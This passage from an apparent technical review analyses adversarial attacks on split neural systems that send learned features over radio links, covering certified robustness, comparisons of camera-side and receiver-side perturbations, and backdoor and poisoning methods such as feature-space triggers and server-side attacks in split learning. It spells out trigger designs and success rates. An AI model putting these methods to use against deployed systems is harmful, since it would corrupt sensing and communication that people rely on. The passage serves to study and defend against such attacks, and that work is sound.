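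The guarantee takes a lot of computing, because nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. They certified correct labels for 49% of the ImageNet photographs they tested, against perturbations of length up to 0.5. Even if the network gives the same answer for every copy, certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies. Voting alone takes much less computing, and a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

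### One noise draw per transmission

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input. A radio link already adds Gaussian noise to the features, but the receiver gets only one noisy copy of each image and acts on that one result, so channel noise alone does not smooth the decoder. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which adapts the method to recognising types of radio signal, also relies on a majority vote over many noisy samples.

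Part of the guarantee still holds for a single transmission, because the expression for the probability of the original class does not depend on a vote. It gives a lower limit on the receiver's accuracy. In the example, the receiver is correct 99.92% of the time without an attack. It is correct at least 94.3% of the time under a perturbation of length 0.5, which is half the certified radius, and at least 50% of the time at the full radius. An attacker who stays inside the radius therefore cannot cause errors more than half the time, which is much weaker than a guarantee that the answer will not change.

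Even this limit holds only if the attacker chooses the perturbation before the noise occurs. An attacker at the camera always does, and so does an outsider who transmits a waveform prepared in advance. The attackers in the experiments of Zhang, Shao and colleagues see the noise first, so the limit does not apply to them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues use, shows how much difference this makes. For any decoder, at least half of all noisy signals lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, where $\mu$ is the error rate without an attack. With two classes, this distance equals $R$. At length $R$, an attacker who chooses without seeing the noise succeeds at most half the time, while one who sees the noise and can find the nearest error succeeds at least half the time.

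The inequality also shows how little power such an attacker needs. Suppose the receiver misreads an image once in a thousand transmissions on a link with 40 real symbols and an SNR of 10 dB. A perturbation 16 dB below the signal is then enough to cause an error for half of the noise draws. If the receiver errs only once in a million transmissions, a perturbation 12.5 dB below the signal is enough. No training method can avoid this limit, although finding the right perturbation may be hard.

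The noise must also be Gaussian and independent between symbols, with a known variance. The simple version of the guarantee fails under fading because $p$ differs for each value of $h$. When the signal in the example fades to half its amplitude, $p$ falls to 0.943 and the radius at the antenna shrinks from 1 to 0.5. Using an error rate averaged over all fades in the formula would hide such cases. A designer can estimate $p$ separately for each level of fading by simulating many transmissions of a test image. An operating receiver cannot make this estimate for a new image because it does not know the clean features.

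To obtain the full guarantee, the receiver can add its own noise to many copies of the received signal and take the decoder's most common answer. This protects the answer for that signal, even against an attacker who has seen the channel noise. It requires more computing time but no extra transmissions, and the added noise reduces accuracy unless the decoder was trained with it. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) describes training on several noisy copies of each signal and notes that received signals, unlike ordinary images, already contain noise. Sending the features several times would also provide copies with independent noise, but it would use up the channel capacity that compression was meant to save.

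### From the receiver back to the sensor

A certified radius at the decoder applies to shifts of the received signal. To protect the camera image, the designer also has to know how far a change in the pixels can move the features. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, split an ordinary image classifier in two and add the noise between the halves, in the same place as the channel in a split system. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant $L$, a pixel change of length $d$ moves the features by at most $Ld$. A radius of $R_z$ at the features therefore guarantees a radius of

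$$R_x = \frac{R_z}{L}$$

at the input.

The linear encoder in the example has $L = 0.2 \times \sqrt{100} = 2$, so a radius of 1 at the receiver becomes 0.5 at the pixels. Spread evenly over 100 pixels, this allows a change of 0.05 per pixel, which is where the score reaches zero. The radius has the same weakness as before for a single transmission, because the receiver may still be wrong almost half the time just inside it.

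No such bound follows for the hard-limited encoder, because it has no finite $L$. Its output jumps from $+1$ to $-1$ as the score crosses zero. The images in the example are still safe against changes smaller than 0.05 per pixel, but showing this requires analyzing the encoder directly. An image with a score just above zero would change class after almost any change against the pattern, and the noise on the link would not correct the error.

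Ordinary learned encoders usually have some value of $L$, but it is hard to calculate, and a loose estimate makes the certified radius too small to be useful. Zeng and colleagues avoid the calculation by building the encoder from layers that preserve distances, which gives $L = 1$. On small colour photographs, certifying an image took about 8 seconds with this method, compared with about 12 when noise was added at the input. Performance fell by 1.5% to 5.9%, depending on the noise level.

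The encoder of a split system must also meet a power limit, so it divides its raw output $\tilde z$ by its length. This amplifies small changes when the length is small, so the normalisation has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the design keeps $\lVert\tilde z\rVert_2$ above some minimum. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) lists certificates that cover encoder, channel and decoder together as future research. It adds that a fixed certificate is harder to establish for links that adapt their settings or retransmit data.

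## Comparing the two test-time attack points

An attacker who cannot interfere with training can still choose between two inputs, the encoder's and the decoder's. They differ in almost every practical respect:

| | Sensing-input attack | Receiver-input attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The scene in front of the sensor, or the device's software | A transmitter in range, or control of the network between the two devices |
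| Knowledge for the strongest attack | Weights of both networks and the range of likely channels | Weights of the decoder, the features in transit, and the gain, phase and timing of the attacker's path |
| Budget and unit | Change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or the area of a patch | Power per symbol, as a PNR or attack-to-signal ratio in decibels; for a man in the middle, a norm limit on the features |
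| Physical reach | Whatever the sensor can see or pick up | Radio range of the receiver; for a man in the middle, anywhere on the route |
| Victims | One device, and every receiver that uses its data | One or more receivers, and every device that sends to them |
| What stops the attacker | Distance, viewing angle, light, people who notice, and secure device software | Path loss, errors in phase and timing, and authentication on digital links |

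The two attacks differ in which victims they affect. A sticker in front of one camera corrupts only that camera's features, but every receiver that uses them gets false information about the scene. A transmitter near a base station can disturb the features from every device that reports to the station on the transmitter's frequencies, and it also disturbs other receivers nearby. *Intelligent Disruption* (2026) models several attackers on a learned link, each with an antenna array that aims a beam at one receiver, and treats interference leaking to the other receivers as inevitable. This leakage is a problem for an attacker who wants only one receiver to fail.

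### Why equal budgets are not equal costs

Latent features, unlike pixels, have no fixed scale. If a designer multiplies every feature by 10 at the encoder's output and divides it by 10 at the decoder's input, the system gives the same answers as before on a noiseless digital link. But a perturbation of 0.01 per feature now has a tenth of its former effect, so the system looks more robust to perturbations of that size. A man-in-the-middle attacker can still produce the original effect by making the perturbation ten times larger.

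On a radio link, the device's power limit and the noise fix the scale, because larger symbols need more power. A ratio such as the PNR therefore gives some indication of the attacker's effort. That effort differs in kind from the effort of changing pixels, where the obstacle is the trouble of printing a pattern or the risk that somebody sees it.

The number of values matters too. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, note that a limit of $\varepsilon_\infty$ on each of $d$ values corresponds to a limit of

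$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}$$

in the $p$-norm. For ordinary length, $p = 2$. A change of 8/255 in each of 3,072 pixel values has a length of 1.74, while the same change in each of 20 features has a length of 0.14. An "equal" budget per value gives the attacker at the camera a perturbation twelve times as long.

The choice of attack budgets can decide which end looks weaker. In their work on adaptive systems, Fallahreyhani and colleagues test pixel changes of up to 12/255 and radio perturbations of up to -5 dB. At these maximum levels, their defended system classifies 60% of images correctly under the pixel attack and 52% under the radio attack. This doesn't show that the receiver is the weaker end, because a larger pixel budget or a weaker attacking transmitter could reverse the order. The -5 dB figure is the attacker's transmit power relative to a fixed reference of 0.5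 watts. The undefended system in the same test transmitted at 1 watt, so the attacker was 8 dB below it, but the system's accuracy still fell to about 19%.

### A first-order measure of leverage

There is a simple way to estimate how much harm a given budget can do at any point in the chain. Let $v$ be the list of values at that point (pixels, features or received symbols) and let $g = \nabla_v L$ be the gradient of the loss there. For a small perturbation,

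$$L(v+\delta) \approx L(v) + g^\top\delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ limits the change in each value, the FGSM perturbation makes the last term as large as possible. The loss then rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$. If $\varepsilon$ limits the length of $\delta$, as a power limit does, the best perturbation points along $g$ and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. In general,

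$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} g^\top\delta = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

$\lVert\cdot\rVert_q$ is the dual norm of $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$, so the leverage of an attack point is the budget times the dual norm of the loss gradient.

For the two ends of a split system with $h = 1$, this gives

$$s_x = \varepsilon\,\big\lVert J_f(x)^\top\nabla_y L\big\rVert_1, \qquad s_y = |q|\sqrt{kP_A}\,\big\lVert\nabla_y L\big\rVert_2.$$

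A steep decoder raises both, because $\nabla_y L$ appears in both.

The TwinViT experiments of Fallahreyhani and colleagues use a pixel budget of 8/255 and a radio budget of -10 dB. Suppose a link sends 20 real features with an average power of 1. A radio perturbation 10 dB below them has a length of $\sqrt{20 \times 0.1} = 1.41$, while the pixel perturbation has a length of 1.74. For the pixel attack to have a larger effect on the decoder, it must move the features by more than 1.41 along the decoder's gradient, so the encoder would have to preserve more than 81% of the perturbation's length in that direction. An encoder that stretches the differences between similar images might do this, but one that has learned to filter out irrelevant detail would not.

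The measure also shows why images tend to look fragile when the budget per value is equal. Designers usually start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, $d$, so a typical gradient value is about $1/\sqrt d$ and the absolute values of all $d$ of them add up to about $\sqrt d$. An untrained network with 3,072 inputs therefore has about 12 times the leverage of one with 20. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this growth for most common network designs before training. In their experiments it persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but weakened when they penalised large gradients more heavily.

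Slim and colleagues tested the measure at three points in the transmitter of a text system. They computed the measure on clean sentences, and it ranked the points in the same order as the damage PGD later did to the reconstructed text. The features just after the encoder were the most fragile. But the order depends on the task. When the same kind of system classified the sentiment of sentences, nearly all the damage came from changes to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the encoder's input.

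Leverage predicts how much the loss rises, not how many answers are wrong. The loss on an image far from any decision boundary can rise a lot without changing the answer. The estimate can also fail completely for large perturbations. A hard-limiting encoder like the one in the 100-pixel example has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so its leverage is zero, even though a large enough pixel change flips the answer. A designer should measure leverage on test images, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a striking difference between gradient sizes on training and test data.

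### One system attacked at both ends

In the surveillance paper, Sagduyu and colleagues attacked both inputs of one system. They used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The encoder sent each image in 40 channel uses over an AWGN link at an SNR of 5 dB. The decoder rebuilt the image, and a classifier identified the digit. All the perturbations came from FGSM.

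An untargeted image perturbation of strength 0.3 reduced accuracy to 0.11, about the level of guessing among ten digits. The mean squared error of the rebuilt images was 0.09, almost five times the 0.019 measured at the same setting without an attack. Sagduyu and colleagues nevertheless describe the error as small and conclude that the attack threatens the meaning of the data more than its transmission. The perturbation was also large, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs on a scale from 0 to 1. A person could probably still read many of the digits, but both the perturbation and the damage to the image would be visible.

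The success rates for targeted attacks also call for caution. For each true digit, the experimenters chose the wrong digit that was easiest to produce, then averaged the success rates for these best cases. They also calculated an average using, for each target digit, the true digit that was easiest to change into it. An attacker who needs one particular change, such as from "intruder" to "empty room", would usually succeed less often.

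Perturbing the received signal sharply reduced accuracy even at a low PNR, while Gaussian jamming needed much more power than the receiver noise to do the same. At an SNR of 5 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, the attacker's power is 5 dB below the signal's, or about a third of it.

The combined attack did the most damage. It added an image perturbation of strength only 0.1 to the radio perturbation, and so reduced the PNR needed to push accuracy below any given level. The first-order formulas explain why. With $h = 1$, the decoder receives approximately

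$$y \approx z + J_f(x)\,\delta_x + qa + n,$$

and the loss rises by

$$(\nabla_y L)^\top\big(J_f(x)\,\delta_x + qa\big).$$

If the attacker chooses each perturbation for maximum effect, the rise is $s_x + s_y$. Both perturbations shift the received signal in a direction that the decoder's gradient shows to be harmful, so their effects add instead of cancelling.

The image perturbation reduces the radio power needed by a larger fraction than it reduces the distance to the decision boundary, because the power needed grows with the square of that distance. Suppose the received signal is at a distance $D$ from the boundary and the image perturbation moves it $c$ closer. The radio perturbation then needs a total received power of $(D-c)^2$ instead of $D^2$. If the image perturbation covers half the distance, the transmitter needs a quarter of the power, or 6 dB less. The error rate can also rise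 by more than the sum of the separate effects. In the 100-pixel example, two perturbations that each cause errors in about 10% of transmissions cause errors in 74% when combined, because in most transmissions neither reaches the boundary alone.

The combined attack unsurprisingly did best, since it could perturb both inputs, each up to its own limit. An attacker with access to both inputs can always leave one unchanged, so a well-chosen combined attack is never weaker than either attack alone. A fairer test would compare attacks with equal total perturbation, but this requires a common scale for pixel changes and perturbation power.

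The attacker must also plan the two perturbations together. If one pushes the output toward "3" and the other toward "8", they may partly cancel. Fallahreyhani and colleagues describe a suitable procedure for their adaptive system that updates the two perturbations in turn, each within its own budget. They include the combined attack in their model, but they measured only the separate attacks.

### The argument that latent features are harder to attack

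Zhang and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on split computing, which they revised in 2025, argue that an attacker does less harm to the features than to the input "with same level of information distortion". Their argument treats the correct label $Y$, the image $X$ and the features $T$ as a Markov chain, $Y \to X \to T$. This means that the features depend on the label only through the image. The data-processing inequality then gives

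$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;T) \ge I(Y;\hat Y),$$

where $\hat Y$ is the decoder's answer. No processing step can add information about the label. They take $I(Y;T)$, the information that the features carry about the label, as the measure of robustness at that layer.

Distortion is the label information that the image has and the features lack. For a Markov chain it equals

$$I(X;Y\mid T) = I(X;Y) - I(Y;T).$$

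Now compare two attacks. In the first, the attacker changes the image to $X_{\text{adv}}$, from which the encoder produces features $T'$. In the second, the image stays clean and the attacker changes the features to $T_{\text{adv}}$. Equal distortion means

$$I(X_{\text{adv}};Y) - I(Y;T') = I(X;Y) - I(Y;T_{\text{adv}}),$$

which we can rearrange as

$$I(Y;T_{\text{adv}}) - I(Y;T') = I(X;Y) - I(X_{\text{adv}};Y).$$

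The attacker computes $X_{\text{adv}}$ from $X$, so by the data-processing inequality $X_{\text{adv}}$ cannot contain more information about the label than $X$ does. The right side is therefore zero or positive, and the features that the attacker changed directly keep at least as much label information as the features computed from the altered image. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two successive layers and conclude that features are more robust when the split is deeper.

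They first checked this on MNIST, using a network of three convolutional layers and one linear layer that classified 99.42% of clean digits correctly. They ran PGD separately on the pixels and on the features after the second layer, with the same limit on how much each value could change. The table includes one of their five estimates of $I(Y;T)$, a lower bound estimated with a method called CPC.

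| Limit per value | Accuracy, image attack | Accuracy, feature attack | Label information, image attack | Label information, feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.68% | 98.89% | 2.25 | 2.26 |
| 0.04 | 88.79% | 93.40% | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| 0.06 | 56.39% | 79.96% | 2.04 | 2.12 |
| 0.08 | 13.54% | 52.26% | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.22% | 20.58% | 1.51 | 1.81 |

At a limit of 0.06, the feature attack leaves accuracy almost 24 points higher than the sensing-input attack, which reduces it to 56%. Accuracy falls steeply around this limit, so a small change in the limit makes a large difference. By interpolation between the published values, the feature attack also reduces accuracy to 56% at a limit of about 0.077, which is 29% higher. A modest rescaling of the features would remove the difference.

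The other estimates of label information follow the same trend but vary widely. With ten equally common digits, the label holds at most $\ln 10 = 2.30$ natural units of information. Two of the methods, which estimate upper bounds, give 9.88 and 27.44 at the smallest image perturbation. These bounds are too loose to show how much information remains. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that none of the estimates is exact and rely on the trend they share.

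The main experiments use 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks classify correctly without an attack. They cover ten attacks, of which four use gradients, three use the network's output scores and three use only its final label. The six networks are VGG16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, each with and without an added bottleneck that compresses the features. In most tests, the attacker perturbs the output of the third of five processing blocks.

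All ten attacks succeeded more often on the image than on the features of ResNet-152 with a bottleneck. On average, the success rate on the image was 57.49% higher. In a second test with three of the attacks, the image was again the easier target in all six architectures. In one comparison, an attack that uses only the final label succeeded almost as often on the features as on the image, with a difference of 0.25%. Those features came from ResNet-50 and were compressed only by JPEG-style coding or rounding, without a bottleneck.

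The table gives the success rate of PGD at different depths, for the smallest and largest limits in that test.

| Network and limit per value | Image | First block | Third block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG16, 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-152, 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-152, 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

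With a limit of 0.003, less than one step on the 255-step scale of a digital image, each additional block makes the attack harder. With five times that limit, the first and third blocks offer almost no protection, and only the last block still offers any. A device that can run only the first layers would therefore gain little protection against a determined man-in-the-middle attacker.

### Does the proof explain the experiments?

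The theorem compares the two attacks at equal distortion, while the experiments compare them under the same limit on the change to each value. A change of 0.06 in every pixel can destroy a very different amount of label information than the same change in every feature, and the experiments do not adjust the limits to make the losses match.

Much of the result also follows from how distortion is defined. For the feature attack, distortion is all the label information lost between the clean image and the altered features. For the image attack, it is only the label information lost between the altered image and its features, which excludes whatever the attacker destroyed in the image itself. That excluded loss, $I(X;Y) - I(X_{\text{adv}};Y)$, is exactly the advantage that the theorem gives to the features. If we measure both losses from the clean image, equal losses leave equal label information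 and the advantage disappears.

Even if we accept the theorem, it may predict no gap. A small adversarial perturbation usually leaves a picture that a person can still read, so $X_{\text{adv}}$ contains as much information about the label as $X$ does. Zhang and colleagues also assume elsewhere in their argument that the perturbation does not change the true mutual information. The right side of the equation is then zero, which satisfies the inequality but cannot explain the 24-point difference in accuracy.

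This exposes a problem with mutual information as a measure. It describes what the best possible decoder could recover, but an attacker faces a decoder that is already trained. If a perturbation made the decoder mistake every "intruder" for "empty room" and vice versa, the receiver would always be wrong, even though the features would still reveal the label perfectly to anyone who knew about the swap. Something similar happens in the MNIST experiment. At a limit of 0.10, the features from attacked images still carry an estimated 1.51 of at most 2.30 units of label information, but the classifier is right only 1.22% of the time.

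FGSM and PGD normally use the true label to increase the loss for the correct class. The perturbation then depends on $Y$ directly as well as through $X$, which can break the chain $Y \to X \to X_{\text{adv}}$. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports an apparent symptom. Networks trained on FGSM images classified new FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, because the perturbation revealed the label. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found the same effect without true labels, so high accuracy on attacked images does not prove that the label leaked. The paper attributes the effect to adversarial training itself, after which a one-step perturbation can lower the loss instead of raising it.

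The chain holds if the image $X$ determines the label $Y$, because a perturbation that uses the label then adds no new information. This is roughly true of clear photographs, but not of noisy radio samples or a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9. For those, an attacker who knows the true label can put information into $X_{\text{adv}}$ that $X$ never had, and the inequality need not hold. If the attacker uses the network's own prediction instead of the true label, the chain still holds.

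### Does a smaller feature space help?

Zhang and colleagues also claim that compression makes features more robust, up to the point where it hurts normal performance. Their formula is

$$I(Y;T_{\text{adv}}) = I^*(Y;T) - \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal T|\,|\mathcal Y|}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $I^*$ is the ideal label information, $|\mathcal T|$ is the number of distinct values the features can take, $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of classes and $n$ is the number of data samples. The last term comes from a bound on estimation error. It limits how far mutual information estimated from $n$ random samples may lie from its true value. The proof then assumes that an adversarial attack pushes the information down to the lower end of this range.

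That step does not follow, because the bound covers error from random sampling, whereas an attacker chooses the worst perturbation. The formula does not include the attacker's budget, so it gives the same result for a change of one part in a million as for a complete rewrite of the features. It also implies that enough data would remove the vulnerability. The bound is also far too large to be useful. Twenty features with two levels each can take $2^{20}$ values. With ten classes and 60,000 samples, the error term is about 43,000 before any constant factor, while the label information is at most 2.30.

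Zhang and colleagues compared the original ResNet-152 with versions that compress the features to 12 channels and to 3. Compressing to 12 channels made attacks less successful and lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 78.31% to 77.47%. Compressing to 3 channels lowered clean accuracy to 70.01% and made most attacks more successful than they were with 12 channels.

Because the limit on each value is fixed, having fewer values shortens the largest perturbation an attacker can make, which explains the first improvement without information theory. This makes the second result more striking. Cutting 12 channels to 3 halves the maximum perturbation length, yet most attacks became more effective, so the remaining features must have become considerably more sensitive.

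*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that could produce such sensitivity. The paper studies networks whose weights are easy to compress because a few neurons or a few directions carry most of the total weight. Suppose a layer has 100 directions and a fixed sum of squared gains. If one direction carries the whole sum, its gain is ten times what each direction would have if all 100 shared the sum equally, so an attacker who finds that direction gets ten times the amplification. The experiments confirm that such networks are easier to attack, and adversarial training does not remove the problem. The paper covers compressible weights and attacks on the input, not a narrow link between two networks, but it still gives a reason not to assume that a smaller representation is safer.

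### Matching the budgets differently

A different way of setting the budget gives the opposite ranking. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, first attack the image and measure how far the features move at each layer. They then set the feature budget in proportion to this movement,

$$\varepsilon_i \propto \operatorname{mean}_x \lVert h_i(x) - h_i(x_{\text{adv}})\rVert_\infty,$$

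where $h_i$ is the part of the network up to layer $i$. With these budgets, networks that had learned to resist attacks on the image were more vulnerable to attacks on their features. The trend was the same on all five image datasets. In general, robustness fell with depth, although it partly recovered in the last layers.

This ranking also depends partly on the choice of budget. If the feature budget covers every movement that an image attack can cause, an attacker on the features can reproduce any of those movements or choose others that no image would produce. With a perfect search, the feature attack would therefore do at least as well as the image attack. Kumari and colleagues base the feature budget on an average movement, so this guarantee is only approximate, but the feature attack still tends to do at least as well.

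Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that, when each value could change by at most the same amount, the features of these particular networks were harder to attack than the input images, especially deep in the network or behind a bottleneck. Kumari and colleagues show how much an attacker gains by changing the features freely within the range that image attacks already reach. Neither limit matches the constraints on a real intruder. An outsider with a transmitter has a power limit, which a designer can estimate from distance and equipment. A man in the middle on an unauthenticated network can replace one image's features with another's without calculating a perturbation.

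## Poisoned training and hidden triggers

An attacker who can interfere with training can create a weakness rather than having to find one in the finished network. Ordinary poisoning makes the network worse on all or most inputs. A backdoor makes the network give an output the attacker chose when a trigger appears, but otherwise leaves its behaviour almost unchanged.

Label flipping is a simple kind of ordinary poisoning. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes dishonest participants systematically changing the class labels in their training data. If an attacker relabels a random 30% of the intruder pictures as "empty room", a network trained with cross-entropy learns to give the "intruder" label a probability of about 0.7 on such pictures. It is less confident but still usually picks the right label. To reverse the answer, the attacker would have to relabel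 more than half of the intruder pictures, and a test on clean pictures would then expose the damage.

A trigger makes poisoning far more efficient because it marks a group of samples in which every label is false. If $\rho$ is the share of poisoned samples, training minimises

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(g(y),c)\big]+\rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(g(y_{\text{trig}}),t)\big],$$

where $y$ is the normal received signal, $c$ is the correct output and $t$ is the attacker's target, which may be a false label or a false picture. In a split system, the attacker can put the trigger in three places:

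$$\begin{aligned}
\text{source data:}\quad & y_{\text{trig}} = h f(x+\Delta)+n\\
\text{air:}\quad & y_{\text{trig}} = h f(x)+n+q\,w\\
\text{channel:}\quad & y_{\text{trig}} = h' f(x)+n'
\end{aligned}$$

The first trigger is a pattern $\Delta$ in the image or other source data. The second is a waveform $w$, which reaches the receiver with path gain $q$. The third is a change in the distribution of the gain $h'$ and noise $n'$, with nothing added to the image or the signal. In each case, the decoder can learn both the normal task and the false answer, provided it can distinguish $y_{\text{trig}}$ from $y$.

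### Who could plant a backdoor

A data supplier can add triggers and change labels in the samples it delivers but does not control how the buyer trains the networks, whereas a supplier of trained networks controls the whole procedure. In their spectrum-sensing study, Sagduyu and colleagues give the example of O-RAN, an open approach to mobile networks in which outside developers can release small programs for tasks such as recognising signals. One of these programs could contain a backdoored network that works reliably until a signal with the trigger arrives.

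A transmitter active while engineers record training signals can insert a waveform into the recordings but normally cannot change their labels. Organisations may also train the networks together without sharing their data or models with each other, and one of them may be dishonest.

### Dishonest partners in joint training

In this last arrangement, known as split learning, the owner of the edge device runs the encoder on its own data and sends the features to a server. The server runs the decoder, computes the loss and returns the gradient with respect to the features, which the device owner uses to update the encoder. Most research on backdoors in split learning covers the case where several organisations hold different data about the same people or objects, so the server combines features from several encoders.

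If a system has only one device, a dishonest owner hardly needs a backdoor, because they can send the features of an empty room whenever they like. A backdoor becomes useful when other devices report on the same scene, because the trigger can then override the features from honest devices.

The VILLAIN attack puts its trigger in the features rather than the raw data. As *VFLIP* (2024) describes, the attacker first infers which training samples belong to the target class. They then choose the features that vary most and add to them a repeating pattern of two positive and two negative shifts, scaled to the features' standard deviation. During training, the attacker randomly deletes parts of the pattern and varies its strength so the decoder learns to respond to imperfect copies. Before planting the trigger, the attacker raises their encoder's learning rate, which makes the decoder rely more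 on their features.

Published success rates for this attack differ widely. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested VILLAIN on small colour photographs with four device owners, one of them dishonest. The attacker poisoned 1% of the features used in training and succeeded 76% of the time. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks in a common setting. On the same photographs, VILLAIN succeeded 9.99% of the time, which is no better than chance with ten classes. Zhao and colleagues found that results depend strongly on details such as network depth and the choice of optimiser, which earlier papers had set differently.

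Some attacks did well in the common setting. One, BackSplitVFL, succeeded 72% to 100% of the time across all six datasets, but on satellite images it also reduced normal accuracy from 66.8% to 57.2%.

Zhao and colleagues also object that every existing attack needs knowledge a device owner should not have, usually some samples already known to belong to the target class. They argue that the server has no obligation to reveal the task or even the number of classes. This objection is good in their example, where an insurer buys data from a maker of wearable devices. It is weaker for a surveillance system, because a company that supplies the cameras presumably knows that the receiver looks for intruders and can label its own pictures.

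Dou and colleagues propose a defence in which the server transforms the features to exaggerate small differences, finds their median and discards any too far from it. In their test, this cut the VILLAIN attack's success rate from 76% to 6% without lowering normal accuracy. The filter assumes that most of the training data are clean, since otherwise the median could be wrong.

A dishonest server faces a different problem. It controls the decoder but cannot put triggers into the device owner's images, and it can influence the encoder only through the gradients it returns. Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, had the server run an extra encoder on its own poisoned images and mix the two losses:

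$$L = \alpha L_{\text{honest}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{poisoned}}.$$

The attack used a large trigger of 8 by 8 pixels. It reached 100% on handwritten digits in the best case, but on pictures of clothing its best result was 78.6% and most attempts failed. It usually did worse when the device ran more of the layers. A likely reason is that the trigger is absent from the honest encoder's training, so the encoder does not learn to preserve it.

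Later attacks control the encoder more closely. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, had already shown that a malicious server can take over the encoder's training to recover private data. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a backdoor attack by Yu and colleagues that forces the encoder's features to resemble those of a model the server has trained in advance.

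*Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) avoids false gradients, which the device owner might notice. The device owner keeps the first and last layers and the labels, and the server runs only the middle layers. The server trains honestly but records the features it receives. After training, it builds an imitation of the device's encoder, using similar public data about a tenth the size of the training set, and works out how a trigger would change the features. It then retrains its own layers to turn the triggered features into ones typical of the target class, using the recorded features to help preserve normal performance. Checking gradients during training cannot reveal this attack because the server changes nothing until training is over.

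### Triggers in the source data

Sagduyu and colleagues also tested a backdoor in their 2022 spectrum-sensing study, where the base station has to tell BPSK signals from QPSK. The trigger was a phase shift of $\pi/5$, which leaves the signal's amplitude unchanged. The attacker shifted some of the BPSK training signals and relabelled them as QPSK. After training, a transmitter could get its BPSK signals classified as QPSK by applying the same shift.

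| Share of training data poisoned | Accuracy, BPSK with trigger | Accuracy, clean BPSK | Accuracy, clean QPSK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Poisoning 10% of the training data made the classifier wrong on 89% of signals with the trigger. Poisoning more of the data raised this rate only slightly and made the attack easier to notice, because the classifier also began to misclassify clean BPSK signals as QPSK. If half of the 4,000 training signals were BPSK, poisoning 40% of the total left only 400 correctly labelled BPSK signals against 2,000 QPSK signals, which would make this mistake more likely.

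The trigger also requires a stable phase reference. If the radio path rotated every signal by an unknown angle, the network could not distinguish a deliberate 36-degree shift from an accidental one.

In *Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022) tested the image version of this attack on handwritten digits. The trigger was a small plus sign near a corner, covering 9 of the 784 pixels. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, 75 channel uses and an SNR of 5 dB, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 80% to 99%, depending on the original digit and the attacker's target digit.

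In this system, a classifier identifies the digit from the rebuilt picture, so the plus sign that serves as the trigger has to survive the encoder, the noise and the decoder. A higher SNR and more channel uses help the attacker because they improve the reconstruction of the whole picture, including the trigger. The spectrum-sensing backdoor also became more effective as the SNR rose, both at the sensor and on the link.

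A short calculation shows the size of the effect. Let the trigger shift the transmitted features by a distance $D$, and let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$ in each real symbol. Even a decoder that knew the clean features would sometimes be wrong about whether the trigger was present. If both cases are equally likely, its lowest possible error rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right).$$

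With $D=\sigma$, the error rate is 31%. If the SNR improves by 10 dB, $\sigma$ falls to 0.316 of its former value and the error rate falls to 5.7%.

Sagduyu and colleagues derive a defence from this effect, which is to use only as much transmit power and as many channel uses as the task needs. This may help against a small, fixed trigger, but an attacker who knows about the policy can plant a larger one. Lower power also makes the legitimate link less reliable, and it could set off a backdoor that responds to poor channels.

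The attacker can add the trigger to the transmitted or received signal instead of the picture. Sagduyu and colleagues suggest calculating how the plus sign changes the features, $f(x+\Delta)-f(x)$, and adding this difference to the signal. For a nonlinear encoder, the difference varies from picture to picture, so an outsider would have to predict the picture or use an approximation.

### A trigger that selects the false picture

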